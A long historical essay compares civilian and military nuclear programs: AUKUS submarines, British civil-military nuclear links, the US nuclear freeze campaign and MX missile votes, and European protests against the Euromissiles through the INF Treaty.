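In September 2021 Australia announced AUKUS, a security partnership with Britain and the United States that would provide it with nuclear-powered submarines carrying conventional weapons. New Zealand immediately said it would not allow the submarines into its waters.

Australia has banned nuclear power stations since the late 1990s. In 2023 its parliament amended the ban so that it would not obstruct the country's planned nuclear-powered submarines, and in 2024 it created a separate naval safety regulator that answers to the defense minister. Nuclear power stations remained illegal, which makes Australia an especially clear example of the contrast between civilian and military nuclear programs. The opposition parties promised to lift the ban and build nuclear power stations, and they lost the 2025 election heavily, though voters were also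 weighing many other issues.

The AUKUS plan has three stages. First, American and British submarines will operate in rotation from a base in Western Australia. The first American submarine will be the USS *Colorado*, according to *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* (Ceder, 2026). Second, the United States will sell Australia at least three Virginia-class submarines, starting in the early 2030s. Third, Britain and Australia will build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, with the first British boat due in the late 2030s and the first Australian one in the early 2040s.

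The plan changed in late May 2026, when the three defense ministers met in Singapore and agreed that Australia would take three used Virginia-class submarines instead of two used and one new (Kent, 2026, *U.S. Commits to Sale of 3 In-Service Virginia Nuclear Subs to Australia*). Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, said this would spare the navy from running four kinds of submarine at once. *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported in October that he still expected to meet the schedule. In November the Australian government added A$88 million over six years to train workers (Singsit, 2026, *Australia commits $60m workforce package for AUKUS*).

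Limited shipyard capacity seems a bigger threat to the schedule than protest. American yards have recently delivered a little over one Virginia-class submarine a year, but the US Navy says it needs more than two a year to supply both countries.

### Britain: power stations for the sake of submarines?

Britain has the same shortage of skilled workers, and Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex think this helps explain its attachment to civilian nuclear power. They argue that a country with nuclear submarines needs reactor engineers, specialist welders and a supply chain that submarine orders alone can't keep busy. In their view, civilian power stations help maintain these skills and suppliers, and electricity customers pay part of what would otherwise be a military cost.

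In 2003 the British government called the economics of new nuclear power stations unattractive. By 2006 it was backing them, and that December it also decided to replace the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles. In *Understanding the Intensity of UK Policy Commitments to Nuclear Power*, Cox, Johnstone and Stirling (2016) argued that one reason for this change was pressure to keep the ability to build submarines. Ministers later guaranteed the Hinkley Point C power station £92.50 per megawatt-hour in 2012 prices for 35 years, about twice the wholesale price at the time. Rolls-Royce, which makes the submarines' reactors, argued in 2017 that a civilian program of small reactors would relieve the Ministry of Defence of some of the burden of maintaining skills. Stirling and Johnstone (2018) extended the argument to other countries in *A Global Picture of Industrial Interdependencies Between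 Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures*.

The UK government long played down any link between civil and military nuclear programs, then began to advertise it. After the government published a civil nuclear roadmap in January 2024, Stirling claimed in the University of Sussex's *Sussex Researchers’ Insights Vindicated in New UK Nuclear Roadmap* that it had effectively stopped denying the military motive. Its 2025 industrial strategy stated the link explicitly, according to Salisbury CND's *Links between civil nuclear and defence nuclear made explicit in Industrial Strategy* (2025), a campaign group's repost of a trade-press report. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update* (2025) describes a single review of nuclear regulation meant to help both sectors grow. The government also wants up to 12 SSN-AUKUS submarines, and Dreadnought Alliance's *UK to expand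 submarine programme in response to Strategic Defence Review* reports a plan to double the intake of apprentices and graduates across civil and defense nuclear work. When London and Washington announced plans for 20 small reactors in 2025, Stirling and Johnstone were skeptical in *UK / US SMR & Military* (2025) that energy security or climate change was the real reason.

These documents show that ministers now see a shared workforce as useful, but not that they would have rejected the power stations without it. The government's stated reasons, cutting carbon emissions and replacing old plants, were real, and other countries without nuclear submarines, such as South Korea, have built reactors for similar reasons. Hinkley Point C also has a French design and a French state-owned developer, so it supports British submarine suppliers less directly than a Rolls-Royce reactor would. A large civilian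 project can also compete with the shipyards for welders.

The United States is a harder case for the theory. It had the largest nuclear navy in the Western alliance and the same reasons to want a healthy civilian industry, yet civilian reactor orders stopped in 1978 and the government did not revive them for decades. Stirling and Johnstone could reply that American submarine orders were large enough to sustain their own suppliers, while Britain's were not. That would make the military motive strongest in countries with a small nuclear fleet, where a gap of a few years between submarine orders can leave a specialist factory without work.

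## The nuclear freeze campaign and the MX missile

Few Americans objected to the Navy's reactors, but in the early 1980s millions voted for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped the production of nuclear weapons, including those carried by the Navy's submarines. In May 1983 the House of Representatives endorsed a version of the freeze, but less than three weeks later it approved money for the MX, a new land-based missile with ten warheads. The campaign never got a freeze treaty, though it probably helped to halve the number of MX missiles that the Air Force put into service.

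### From a four-page proposal to ten state ballots

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts, told the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival that December that most Americans would support a halt if the Soviet Union had to stop too. In April 1980, she and three religious peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a four-page proposal for a freeze by both countries. She argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes her plan for the campaign's next four years, which was to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then Middle America, and only then take the issue into elections.

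Activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it approved it. Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a history based on White House files, notes that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Ronald Reagan carried the same day. This was encouraging, but it also meant that many people would vote for both a freeze and a candidate who promised more weapons.

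Much of the freeze campaign's support came in reaction to Reagan. Members of his administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. His first budget plan would have raised yearly defense spending from $162 billion to $343 billion in five years while cutting 83 social programs, according to Jon Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011). Then a recession pushed unemployment above 10 percent, and the military budget looked even worse to people who had lost their jobs.

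In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a nuclear freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political demonstration in the country's history. That fall, ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties voted on the freeze, and about a third of the national electorate could take part. Of the ten states, only Arizona rejected it. A speaker in a later House debate put the overall vote at 60 percent in favor. Across five polls in 1983, support averaged 72 percent and opposition 20 percent, almost the same as the year before.

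These referendums were requests to Washington and Moscow and could not stop any weapon. Suffolk County had delayed a reactor's license by refusing to plan an evacuation, but Meyer points out that state and local officials have no means of controlling nuclear weapons policy.

The support was also shallower than it looked. Maar cites a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982 in which 60 percent favored a freeze but 43 percent had not heard of the freeze campaign. In California the freeze measure passed by only 52 to 48 percent, after its supporters spent about $2 million on advertising. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, who had opposed the measure, to the Senate. One activist complained that the campaign had put advertising ahead of local networks that could send a congressman a hundred letters at short notice.

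### How the White House fought back

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in Congress. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, feared that the freeze campaign could weaken support in Congress for new weapons and hurt Reagan in the 1984 election. He organized a group from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, and told its members to travel the country speaking against the freeze.

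Reagan's aides disagreed about how to counter the freeze movement. Red Cavaney warned in an April memo that the administration would find it very hard to neutralize the movement and should not deride people who held sincere moral beliefs. James Cicconi wanted to adopt the word "freeze" to win over some of the movement's supporters. Others hoped to use the issue of abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who were drafting a letter against the arms race. Reagan told the Oklahoma legislature that a freeze did not go far enough, and two weeks later told reporters that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. In November he said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign. An FBI report, partly released the following March, found that the Soviet Union did not control the campaign.

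Peterson thinks the administration decided to attack the freeze campaign directly only after its losses in the 1982 midterm elections. On March 8, 1983, Reagan criticized the freeze before a convention of evangelicals, in the speech remembered for calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to develop defenses, some of them in space, that could destroy missiles in flight. The plan let him promise people safety from nuclear war without giving up any weapon he wanted. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such a defense to him the previous summer, partly as an answer to the freeze.

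### Shelters in Utah and Nevada

The MX was more exposed to opposition than other new weapons because there was no agreement on where to put it. Military planners feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. A new missile in the same silos would be just as vulnerable, so the Carter administration decided to hide it. The Air Force would build 4,600 shelters in the desert valleys of Utah and Nevada and move 200 missiles among them, with 23 shelters for each missile. An attacker who didn't know which shelters were occupied would have to hit them all, which would take 9,200 warheads at two per shelter. Critics replied that the Soviet Union could build more warheads.

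The scheme would have affected about 25,000 square miles, much of it de facto wilderness, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *MX Missile I* (1980). Ranchers feared losing grazing land and water. The League complained in its *1980 Scorecard Vote* (1980) that the Air Force had not discussed the possible threat to the region's groundwater. The House rejected a proposal by Dan Marriott, a Utah congressman, to keep the Air Force off public land until the Pentagon had reported on the effects and on whether other states could take the missiles.

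In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church, to which most people in Utah belonged, came out against the plan. They objected to the arms race in general and to what the project would do to the region's scarce water and small communities. This was awkward for Reagan, who had won Utah by a wider margin than any other state. Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, his friend and campaign chairman, opposed the shelters too.

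These opponents had more in common with the neighbors of a planned power station than with the freeze campaign, because the Air Force had named a place and needed its land and water. It had to write an environmental impact statement and get an act of Congress to take over so much public land. Even so, the House rejected, by 201 to 207, an amendment that would have barred spending on any basing plan until both chambers had approved it, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Basing Mode* (1981).

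Reagan cancelled the shelters that October. Local opposition surely made this easier, but he and his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, also doubted that the shelters would protect the missiles. The freeze campaign deserves little of the credit because it had barely begun to attract national attention. Reagan still wanted 100 of the missiles, so the decision had so far changed only where they would go.

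### Dense pack and the refusal of December 1982

Reagan's next plan, known as dense pack, was to put the MX missiles in hardened silos close together in Wyoming. In theory, the first Soviet warheads to explode there would wreck those arriving just behind them. Three of the five Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the plan. On December 7, 1982, the House voted 245 to 176 to remove the $988 million Reagan wanted to build the first missiles, with fifty Republicans voting against the president. Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted* called the margin surprisingly decisive. Alexander Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called the outcome the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history and credited the freeze movement.

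The freeze campaign deserves some of that credit. Representative Geraldine Ferraro of New York, who had twice voted for the MX, switched sides and mentioned her support for the freeze when she explained why, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*. Members of Congress had also just been through an election in which voters seemed to want less military spending. Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming planned to vote for the missile even though, he said, his bishop and many people in his church supported the freeze.

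The next day, Time reported, the House refused to cut $3.9 billion for the B-1 bomber or $3.5 billion for a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. The freeze would have stopped new bombers as well as new missiles, so if it had been the main reason for the MX vote, the B-1 should have been at risk too. It seems more likely that the campaign made members more willing to vote against a nuclear weapon, and that dense pack gave them a respectable military reason to choose the MX.

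The refusal was also temporary. Congress kept paying for research, and it withheld production money only until the administration proposed a basing plan both chambers would accept.

### The votes of May 1983

Reagan referred the problem to a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been President Ford's national security adviser. Its members and senior advisers included two former secretaries of state and four former secretaries of defense, one of whom, Harold Brown, had held the post when Carter chose the shelters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reports that the group held 31 meetings and heard from 203 experts, and praises its unanimous report as a skillful political compromise.

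The Scowcroft Commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, which both earlier plans had tried to avoid. It argued that the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying American silos, bombers and submarines all at once, so the vulnerability of the silos mattered less than people had feared. For Democrats who worried about the arms race, it also recommended that the Air Force develop a small missile with a single warhead, which would be a less tempting target than one with ten. It further recommended that the administration change its position in the arms talks to put more weight on limiting warheads than missiles. Reagan accepted the report in April.

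Meanwhile the House was considering the freeze for the second time. The first attempt had failed in August 1982, when members replaced the original wording with a version closer to Reagan's, which postponed the freeze until both sides had made deep cuts (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The vote was 204 to 202, according to Southern Changes' *The Freeze Down South*. The Democrats then gained 26 seats in the midterms, and the sponsors tried again in March 1983.

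Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of those sponsors, told Reagan's supporters that they were welcome to want the MX and a new submarine missile. "We don't want to build them," he said, according to Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. Opponents prolonged the debate for nearly two months and used the time to amend the resolution. The most important amendment, which passed by 221 to 203, required weapons cuts to follow the freeze within a period the negotiators would set. Both sides understood that the freeze would lapse if the cuts did not come in time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

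The House passed the amended freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149. It was not binding, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it. The sponsors had also agreed to let the United States keep modernizing and deploying its weapons until it and the Soviet Union ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons with others of the same type. The next day Reagan said he especially welcomed the amendment on cuts (Reagan Library 1983). Later that year the Senate set aside Kennedy's freeze proposal by 58 to 40.

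On May 24 the House approved the MX spending by 239 to 186. The Senate approved it the next day by 59 to 39, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*98th Congress > Senate > Vote 114*).

The totals are enough to show that many House members voted for both the freeze and the missile. The two roll calls are Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* and Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. The House has 435 seats, so the smallest possible overlap is

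278 + 239 − 435 = 82

At least 82 members who had voted for the freeze, about three in ten of its supporters, voted for the MX less than three weeks later. They supplied at least a third of the votes for the missile, and if 27 of them had voted the other way, it would have lost. The real number was probably higher than 82, since the overlap would be that small only if every member who had not voted for the freeze then voted for the MX.

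The House's votes for the freeze and the MX were not strictly inconsistent. The resolution allowed new weapons until there was a treaty, and the Scowcroft Commission had presented the MX as part of a bargain that would make a treaty more likely. Maar understandably takes the votes as proof that the House's commitment to the freeze was mostly rhetorical, and the activists who had collected signatures for two years had every right to feel cheated. Norman Dicks, a Washington Democrat, had helped round up votes against the missile in December, but by May he was one of several Democrats who had negotiated with the White House and now supported it. Members like Dicks could tell voters that they favored arms control while assuring the Pentagon of their support for the MX.

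Eighteen Republican senators also had doubts. They wrote to Reagan on May 26 that their votes to test the missile did not mean they agreed that 100 were needed, according to a press clipping in the Reagan Library's *MX Missiles* (1983). They expected him to change his arms control position, develop the small missile and accept a gradual reduction on both sides. If all eighteen had voted no the day before, the Senate would have rejected the MX by 57 to 41.

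### Fifty missiles

Representative Les AuCoin of Oregon warned his colleagues that May that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently cancelled after reaching this stage of funding, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984). He was right about the MX, but support for it in the House soon began to slip. The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) reported a much closer result in July, and the votes stayed close after that:

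| House vote | For the missile | Against |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982, production money | 176 | 245 |
| May 1983, flight tests and basing | 239 | 186 |
| July 1983, production of the first 27 | 220 | 207 |
| November 1983, production money | 217 | 208 |
| March 1985, production of 21 more | 217 | 210 |

Southern Democrats helped save the MX missile in 1983 and 1984. In March 1985 Reagan timed the vote on 21 more missiles to coincide with new arms talks in Geneva and argued that the talks' success depended on the MX. He brought his chief negotiator home for a day to lobby the House. The Democratic speaker, Tip O'Neill, thought the trip had changed about six votes and decided the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985).

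Reagan then asked for 48 more missiles but lost some of the moderate Democrats who had been helping him. Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia, who had voted for the missile in March, led an effort to limit it. Congress capped the MX at 50 missiles in existing silos until the administration found a safer way to base them, which it never did. The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects, OKs 12 MXs* reported that the House voted 211 to 208 that October to stop buying the missile, then reversed itself the same day. The Air Force put the 50 missiles into silos in Wyoming and kept the last of them in service until 2005.

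The cap on the MX, for which freeze supporters had lobbied hard, was the closest that opponents came to stopping a major weapon in these years. But it depended on the missile's vulnerability, in fixed silos, to the attack it was supposed to survive. Even conservatives with no sympathy for the freeze could see this problem. The new submarine missile didn't have it, and Congress kept funding that missile.

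### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

By 1984 the freeze campaign was in trouble, and news coverage of it had already fallen off. The Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, never made arms control a defining issue, and Reagan won 49 states. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older group that had opposed nuclear tests since the 1950s, to form what is now Peace Action.

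Meyer explains this decline by arguing that protest shrinks when political institutions seem able to manage a problem again, whether or not they have solved it. The freeze fits this explanation well. Supporters got a resolution from the House, Democratic defense experts got a say in arms policy through the bargain over the Scowcroft report, and the public heard Reagan talk about arms control and missile defense. Each made another mass rally seem less urgent, while military spending kept rising. Maar similarly calls the campaign a victim of its own success, since politicians found that they would lose little by endorsing a freeze. A book excerpt on the publisher Macmillan's site partly blames the campaign's moderation, arguing that leaders could adopt its language without conceding much because it had no militant wing.

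Wittner gives the campaign far more credit. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed cutting ballistic missile warheads by at least a third. Wittner's best evidence comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state. Shultz recalled Reagan saying in the fall of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, and David Cortright, who directed SANE in the 1980s, also credit the movement with softening Reagan's language and helping to revive arms talks.

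Peterson thinks Wittner overstates the freeze campaign's influence. Reagan had favored abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, so he did not get the idea from the freeze movement, and his staff treated the campaign mainly as a threat to his reelection. In his diary for the day of the large New York rally, Reagan mentioned a terrible film he had watched but not the rally. Peterson argues that missile defense gave voters an attractive alternative and that the campaign had lost its force before the 1984 election. But most of his documents date from 1982, so they are better evidence of how the White House fought the campaign than of why it faded. Maar adds that the campaign also suffered after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made it harder to argue for trusting Moscow.

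Meyer's explanation of the decline fits the polls better. Support for a freeze held steady from 1982 to 1983, so public rejection of the proposal does not explain why the campaign began to fade. Instead, fewer supporters thought the issue needed their time or should decide their vote.

Wittner has the better case on Reagan's language, and some of the evidence comes from the files that Peterson used. In April 1982, Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, responded to the freeze campaign and the public's fear of nuclear war by urging colleagues to emphasize the president's role as a peacemaker. That same month, Reagan began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war. However, the memos show a plan for better publicity and no plan to build fewer weapons.

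The campaign's effect on arms talks is harder to establish. Reagan had announced new talks in the fall of 1981, before the freeze reached Congress, when protests in Western Europe were already large. Many observers thought his first proposals were designed for the Soviet Union to refuse. His tone softened further in January 1984, in a speech about an American couple and a Soviet couple who meet and talk about their children. The campaign was weaker by then, so its direct pressure can't fully explain the change. The coming election and Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons probably mattered more.

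The big agreements came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Wittner argues that the movement influenced them through Gorbachev, who met Western activists often and said that he had absorbed their ideas. He may well have meant it, but praising the activists also put pressure on their governments, and he had another reason to seek agreements because his failing economy could not afford the arms race. Meyer suggests that the campaign's influence was more indirect. It pushed Reagan back toward arms control, on this account, and that made it easier for Gorbachev to pursue reform.

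Wittner also claims that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, when both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. This is wrong, at least about deployment. In 1990 the US Navy began to deploy the Trident II, the new submarine missile that Markey had not wanted to build. It kept adding more after the Soviet Union collapsed and still relies on them.

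## Western Europe: American weapons kept where nuclear power was given up

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In the early 1980s, huge numbers of people in Italy and West Germany had also protested against new American nuclear missiles. The United States deployed the missiles anyway, and removed them only under a treaty with the Soviet Union. American nuclear bombs, which the treaty did not cover, are still in both countries.

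### The missile decision of 1979

The dispute started with the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could hit any West European capital but could not reach most of the United States. It carried three warheads and was hard to find because it travelled on a truck. American and Soviet negotiators had left missiles of this range out of their talks on strategic arms.

Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democratic chancellor of West Germany, complained about this gap in a London speech in October 1977. He feared what strategists called decoupling. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe, so if the Soviet Union threatened West Germany with SS-20s, an American president would have to respond with intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities. A president might decide not to risk Chicago to defend Hamburg, and Soviet leaders who knew this could bully the West Germans without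 firing a missile.

Nearly 400 SS-20s were in place before the West installed a single comparable weapon, according to *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* (Cary, 2019). But some specialists doubted Schmidt's reasoning. *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* (Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues) reports that Britain's chief nuclear strategist, Michael Quinlan, did not believe a nuclear war could stay confined to Europe. It adds that American work on the new missiles began around 1970, long before the SS-20 worried anyone in NATO.

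On December 12, 1979, NATO's ministers agreed to negotiate limits on these missiles and, if the talks failed, to deploy 572 American ones from late 1983. West Germany would receive all 108 Pershing IIs, which were fast ballistic missiles. The other 464 were cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar. NATO divided them among West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, partly so that the West Germans would not be alone in accepting missiles.

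### The protests and the Bundestag vote

West German protests grew quickly. About 100,000 people demonstrated at a Protestant church congress in Hamburg in June 1981, and about 300,000 in Bonn, the capital, that October. On October 22, 1983, well over a million people protested across the country, according to Hoyer (2022), in *Anti-nuclear bomb Germany changing its mind*. More than 200,000 of them formed a human chain 108 kilometers long between Stuttgart and Neu-Ulm. The crowds included priests, Communists, trade unionists and some soldiers who had orders to stay away. According to Gassert (2012), in *Arbeit am Konsens im Streit um den Frieden*, many of the organizers came from the environmental movement, which had already spent years fighting power stations.

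Supporters of the missiles often claimed that Moscow was behind the protests. Communists sat on some of the organizing committees, but Ziemann (2009) argues convincingly in *A Quantum of Solace?* that they could not have set the agenda for so many independent groups.

The dispute split Schmidt's party and helped end his chancellorship. In September 1982 his coalition partners, the Free Democrats, left the government, officially over the budget. Two weeks later they helped replace him with the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl. Kohl won the election of March 1983, in which the Greens, founded three years earlier by people from both anti-nuclear movements, won their first seats in parliament, 27 in all.

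Hoyer suggests that neither established party gave voters a real way to oppose the missiles, because a Social Democratic chancellor had asked for them. That was less true by 1983, when the Social Democrats were turning against deployment. At their party congress that November, only 14 of about 400 delegates sided with Schmidt. The journalist Josef Joffe, whom Becker-Schaum and colleagues cite, had a better explanation for the election result. He thought voters cared less about foreign policy than about economic and social issues, and more than two million West Germans were out of work. The American freeze campaign also had trouble turning sympathy into votes.

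The Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, considered NATO's missile decision 37 times before it voted on November 22, 1983. It approved the deployment of 108 Pershing IIs and 96 cruise missiles by 286 votes to 226. The first missiles arrived within days, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva.

Opponents also went to court. In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to stop the deployment. A year later it rejected a case brought by the Greens, who argued that the government needed an act of parliament to accept the missiles. It ruled that the government could consent to the deployment under its existing powers over foreign and defense policy. The missiles' opponents therefore had nothing like a reactor's construction permit to challenge.

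### How the Dutch put off a decision

Delay worked better in the Netherlands, where the government was supposed to take 48 cruise missiles. The Christian Democrats, who were in every Dutch coalition of the period, were divided. Never Was' *American Cruise Missiles Divide Europe* describes a mainly Catholic right wing that wanted the missiles and a left wing, including many Reformed Protestants, that opposed them. A few dissenters in parliament could bring down a cabinet. So the Dutch government accepted NATO's plan in 1979 but postponed deciding whether to take the missiles, and its successors kept postponing the decision.

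Protests gave them a good reason to wait. About 550,000 people marched in The Hague in October 1983. As a share of the population, that was roughly twice the turnout in West Germany a week earlier.

Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers then proposed a compromise that most of his party could accept. In June 1984 (Never Was puts it in 1983), his cabinet announced that it would take the missiles only if the Soviet Union increased its number of SS-20s by November 1985. The Soviet Union added more. On October 26, 1985, opponents handed Lubbers 3.7 million signatures, equal to a quarter of the Dutch population. Six days later the cabinet accepted the missiles anyway, but scheduled their deployment for 1988.

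Lubbers told Never Was in 2012 that he had reason to think the cruise missiles might never come. He said Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, had brought him a message from Gorbachev, who expected a deal with Reagan and advised Lubbers to stall. This is a politician's memory of events 27 years earlier, and it flatters him, but the late delivery date fits the story. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in December 1987, and no cruise missile ever reached the Netherlands.

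The petition did not change the cabinet's decision. The earlier years of delay mattered more, and they depended on divisions within a party that every coalition needed. The Dutch campaign also did not remove the American nuclear bombs at Volkel, a Dutch air base. In 2013 Lubbers revealed that 22 were still there and called them pointless.

### The zero option

Under the treaty of 1987, both sides gave up the missiles altogether. This idea, known as the zero option, was older than the protests of the 1980s. Cary traces it to officials in Bonn, who were circulating a version in September 1979, before NATO made its decision. The West German and Dutch governments wanted the alliance to say publicly that it would need no new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, which they hoped would calm opposition at home. The Carter administration refused because it feared that false hopes of disarmament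 would prevent the deployment.

Reagan proposed the zero option in a speech on November 18, 1981, timed to reach a European audience. That evening Richard Burt of the State Department told the peace activist Mary Kaldor that officials had taken the idea from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that Burt chuckled as he said it. The German documents suggest that the banners were not the only source.

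Most of the officials involved expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union would have to destroy hundreds of missiles it had already deployed, in Asia as well as Europe. In return, the United States would cancel missiles that had not yet arrived and that European parliaments might reject anyway. The deal would not limit British and French nuclear missiles, which could also hit the Soviet Union.

Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who pushed the proposal through, did not see this as a drawback, since he wanted the American missiles deployed and had little interest in an agreement. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that the offer was "not negotiable" and would look like propaganda. Weinberger, the defense secretary, at first worried that the Soviets might accept, but by October he was arguing that a Soviet refusal would leave the Europeans no alternative to deployment. Thomas Graham,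 who worked at the government's arms control agency, later called the proposal "a formula for stalemate". The directive that made it official policy included no fallback position for American negotiators.

The chief negotiators worked out a compromise of their own in July 1982, during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II. Both governments turned it down.

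After the Soviet walkout in 1983, talks did not resume until March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. He and Reagan agreed on the outline of a missile deal in Iceland in October 1986, but Gorbachev would not sign it unless Reagan also limited his missile defense program. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on December 8, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

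### Did protest or deployment produce the treaty?

People who credit the deployment can point out that Moscow rejected the zero option when NATO had no new missiles in Europe and accepted it when NATO had hundreds. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from Gorbachev's memoirs, where he wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head" (quoted in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). He meant above all the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet targets in 5 to 8 minutes according to peace groups and Moscow, or 15 to 20 according to NATO's experts. Either way, Soviet leaders would have had almost no time to work out whether an attack was real.

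On this view, the protests may have delayed an agreement. As long as Western parliaments seemed likely to refuse the missiles, the Soviet Union had little reason to make concessions to keep them out. Schmidt told Soviet leaders more than once that they were overestimating the peace movement.

Wittner gives the protesters the main credit and has good evidence about the origin of Reagan's offer. In early 1981 Weinberger and Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, were in no hurry to negotiate. Schmidt and other European leaders, under pressure at home, insisted on talks. Reagan later wrote that his proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". His aide Robert McFarlane said the most plausible way to defend the missiles was to show willingness to do away with them. Because Reagan had made the offer publicly, he could hardly withdraw it when Gorbachev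 accepted, although some NATO generals and conservative politicians in Bonn had second thoughts in 1987.

Protest probably explains why the American offer was zero, although American officials adopted the protesters' demand in order to save the deployment that the protesters were trying to stop. The deployment explains why Moscow eventually had something to gain by accepting. But neither explains the timing very well. The Soviet leaders of 1984 faced the same missiles and the same offer, and they stayed away from the talks. Moscow accepted only under a new leader who wanted to spend less on weapons. Wittner's broader conclusion, that arms control in this period resulted primarily from a citizens' campaign, seems too strong for this treaty.

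The movement's influence is clearer a few years later, when NATO wanted new short-range missiles for West Germany. Becker-Schaum and colleagues write that Kohl's government did not think another public fight over missiles was feasible. The United States dropped the plan in 1990.

In 2014, the Obama administration began accusing Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended on August 2, 2019, after 32 years. Gassert and colleagues describe a short-lived outcry and were surprised by how few Europeans seemed worried.

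### Italy's vote of 1987

The INF Treaty did not cover bombs dropped from aircraft. The United States keeps some of these bombs in Europe under nuclear sharing, a NATO arrangement in which allied aircraft would drop them in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and nobody may use them without the American president's approval. *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (Höller, 2026) lists Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey as hosts.

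On November 8 and 9, 1987, a month before Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty, Italians voted in three referendums on nuclear power. The year before, the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had sent radioactive fallout across Europe. One referendum repealed the national government's power to choose a site for a plant without local authorities' agreement, and about 80 percent voted for it. The others ended payments to towns that accepted plants and stopped the state electricity company from joining nuclear projects abroad. These changes were fairly technical, and none required closing a power station, but politicians took the results as a rejection of nuclear power. The government halted construction and in 1990 formally closed the last two reactors. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected the idea in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident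 in Japan.

Italians could not have used the same kind of referendum against the bombs. Article 75 of their constitution lets voters repeal laws by referendum, but not laws that authorize the ratification of treaties. The agreements that govern American bases in Italy are also partly secret, so campaigners had no ordinary statute to challenge. American cruise missiles were still at Comiso, in Sicily, when Italians voted against nuclear power. The United States later withdrew the missiles under the INF Treaty, but the bombs remained at two northern air bases, Aviano and Ghedi.

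Italy may lift its ban on nuclear power while the American bombs remain. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government approved a draft law to bring reactors back.

### The attempt to remove the bombs from Germany

The Bundestag first approved nuclear sharing in March 1958. Hoyer reports that about 1.5 million people protested that spring and that surveys found more than 80 percent opposed to nuclear weapons on German soil. The United States may have kept as many as 5,000 nuclear weapons in West Germany at the peak, but it had withdrawn most of them by the early 1990s. A Bundestag paper from 2022 cites an estimate of about 20 bombs, all at Büchel air base in Rhineland-Palatinate.

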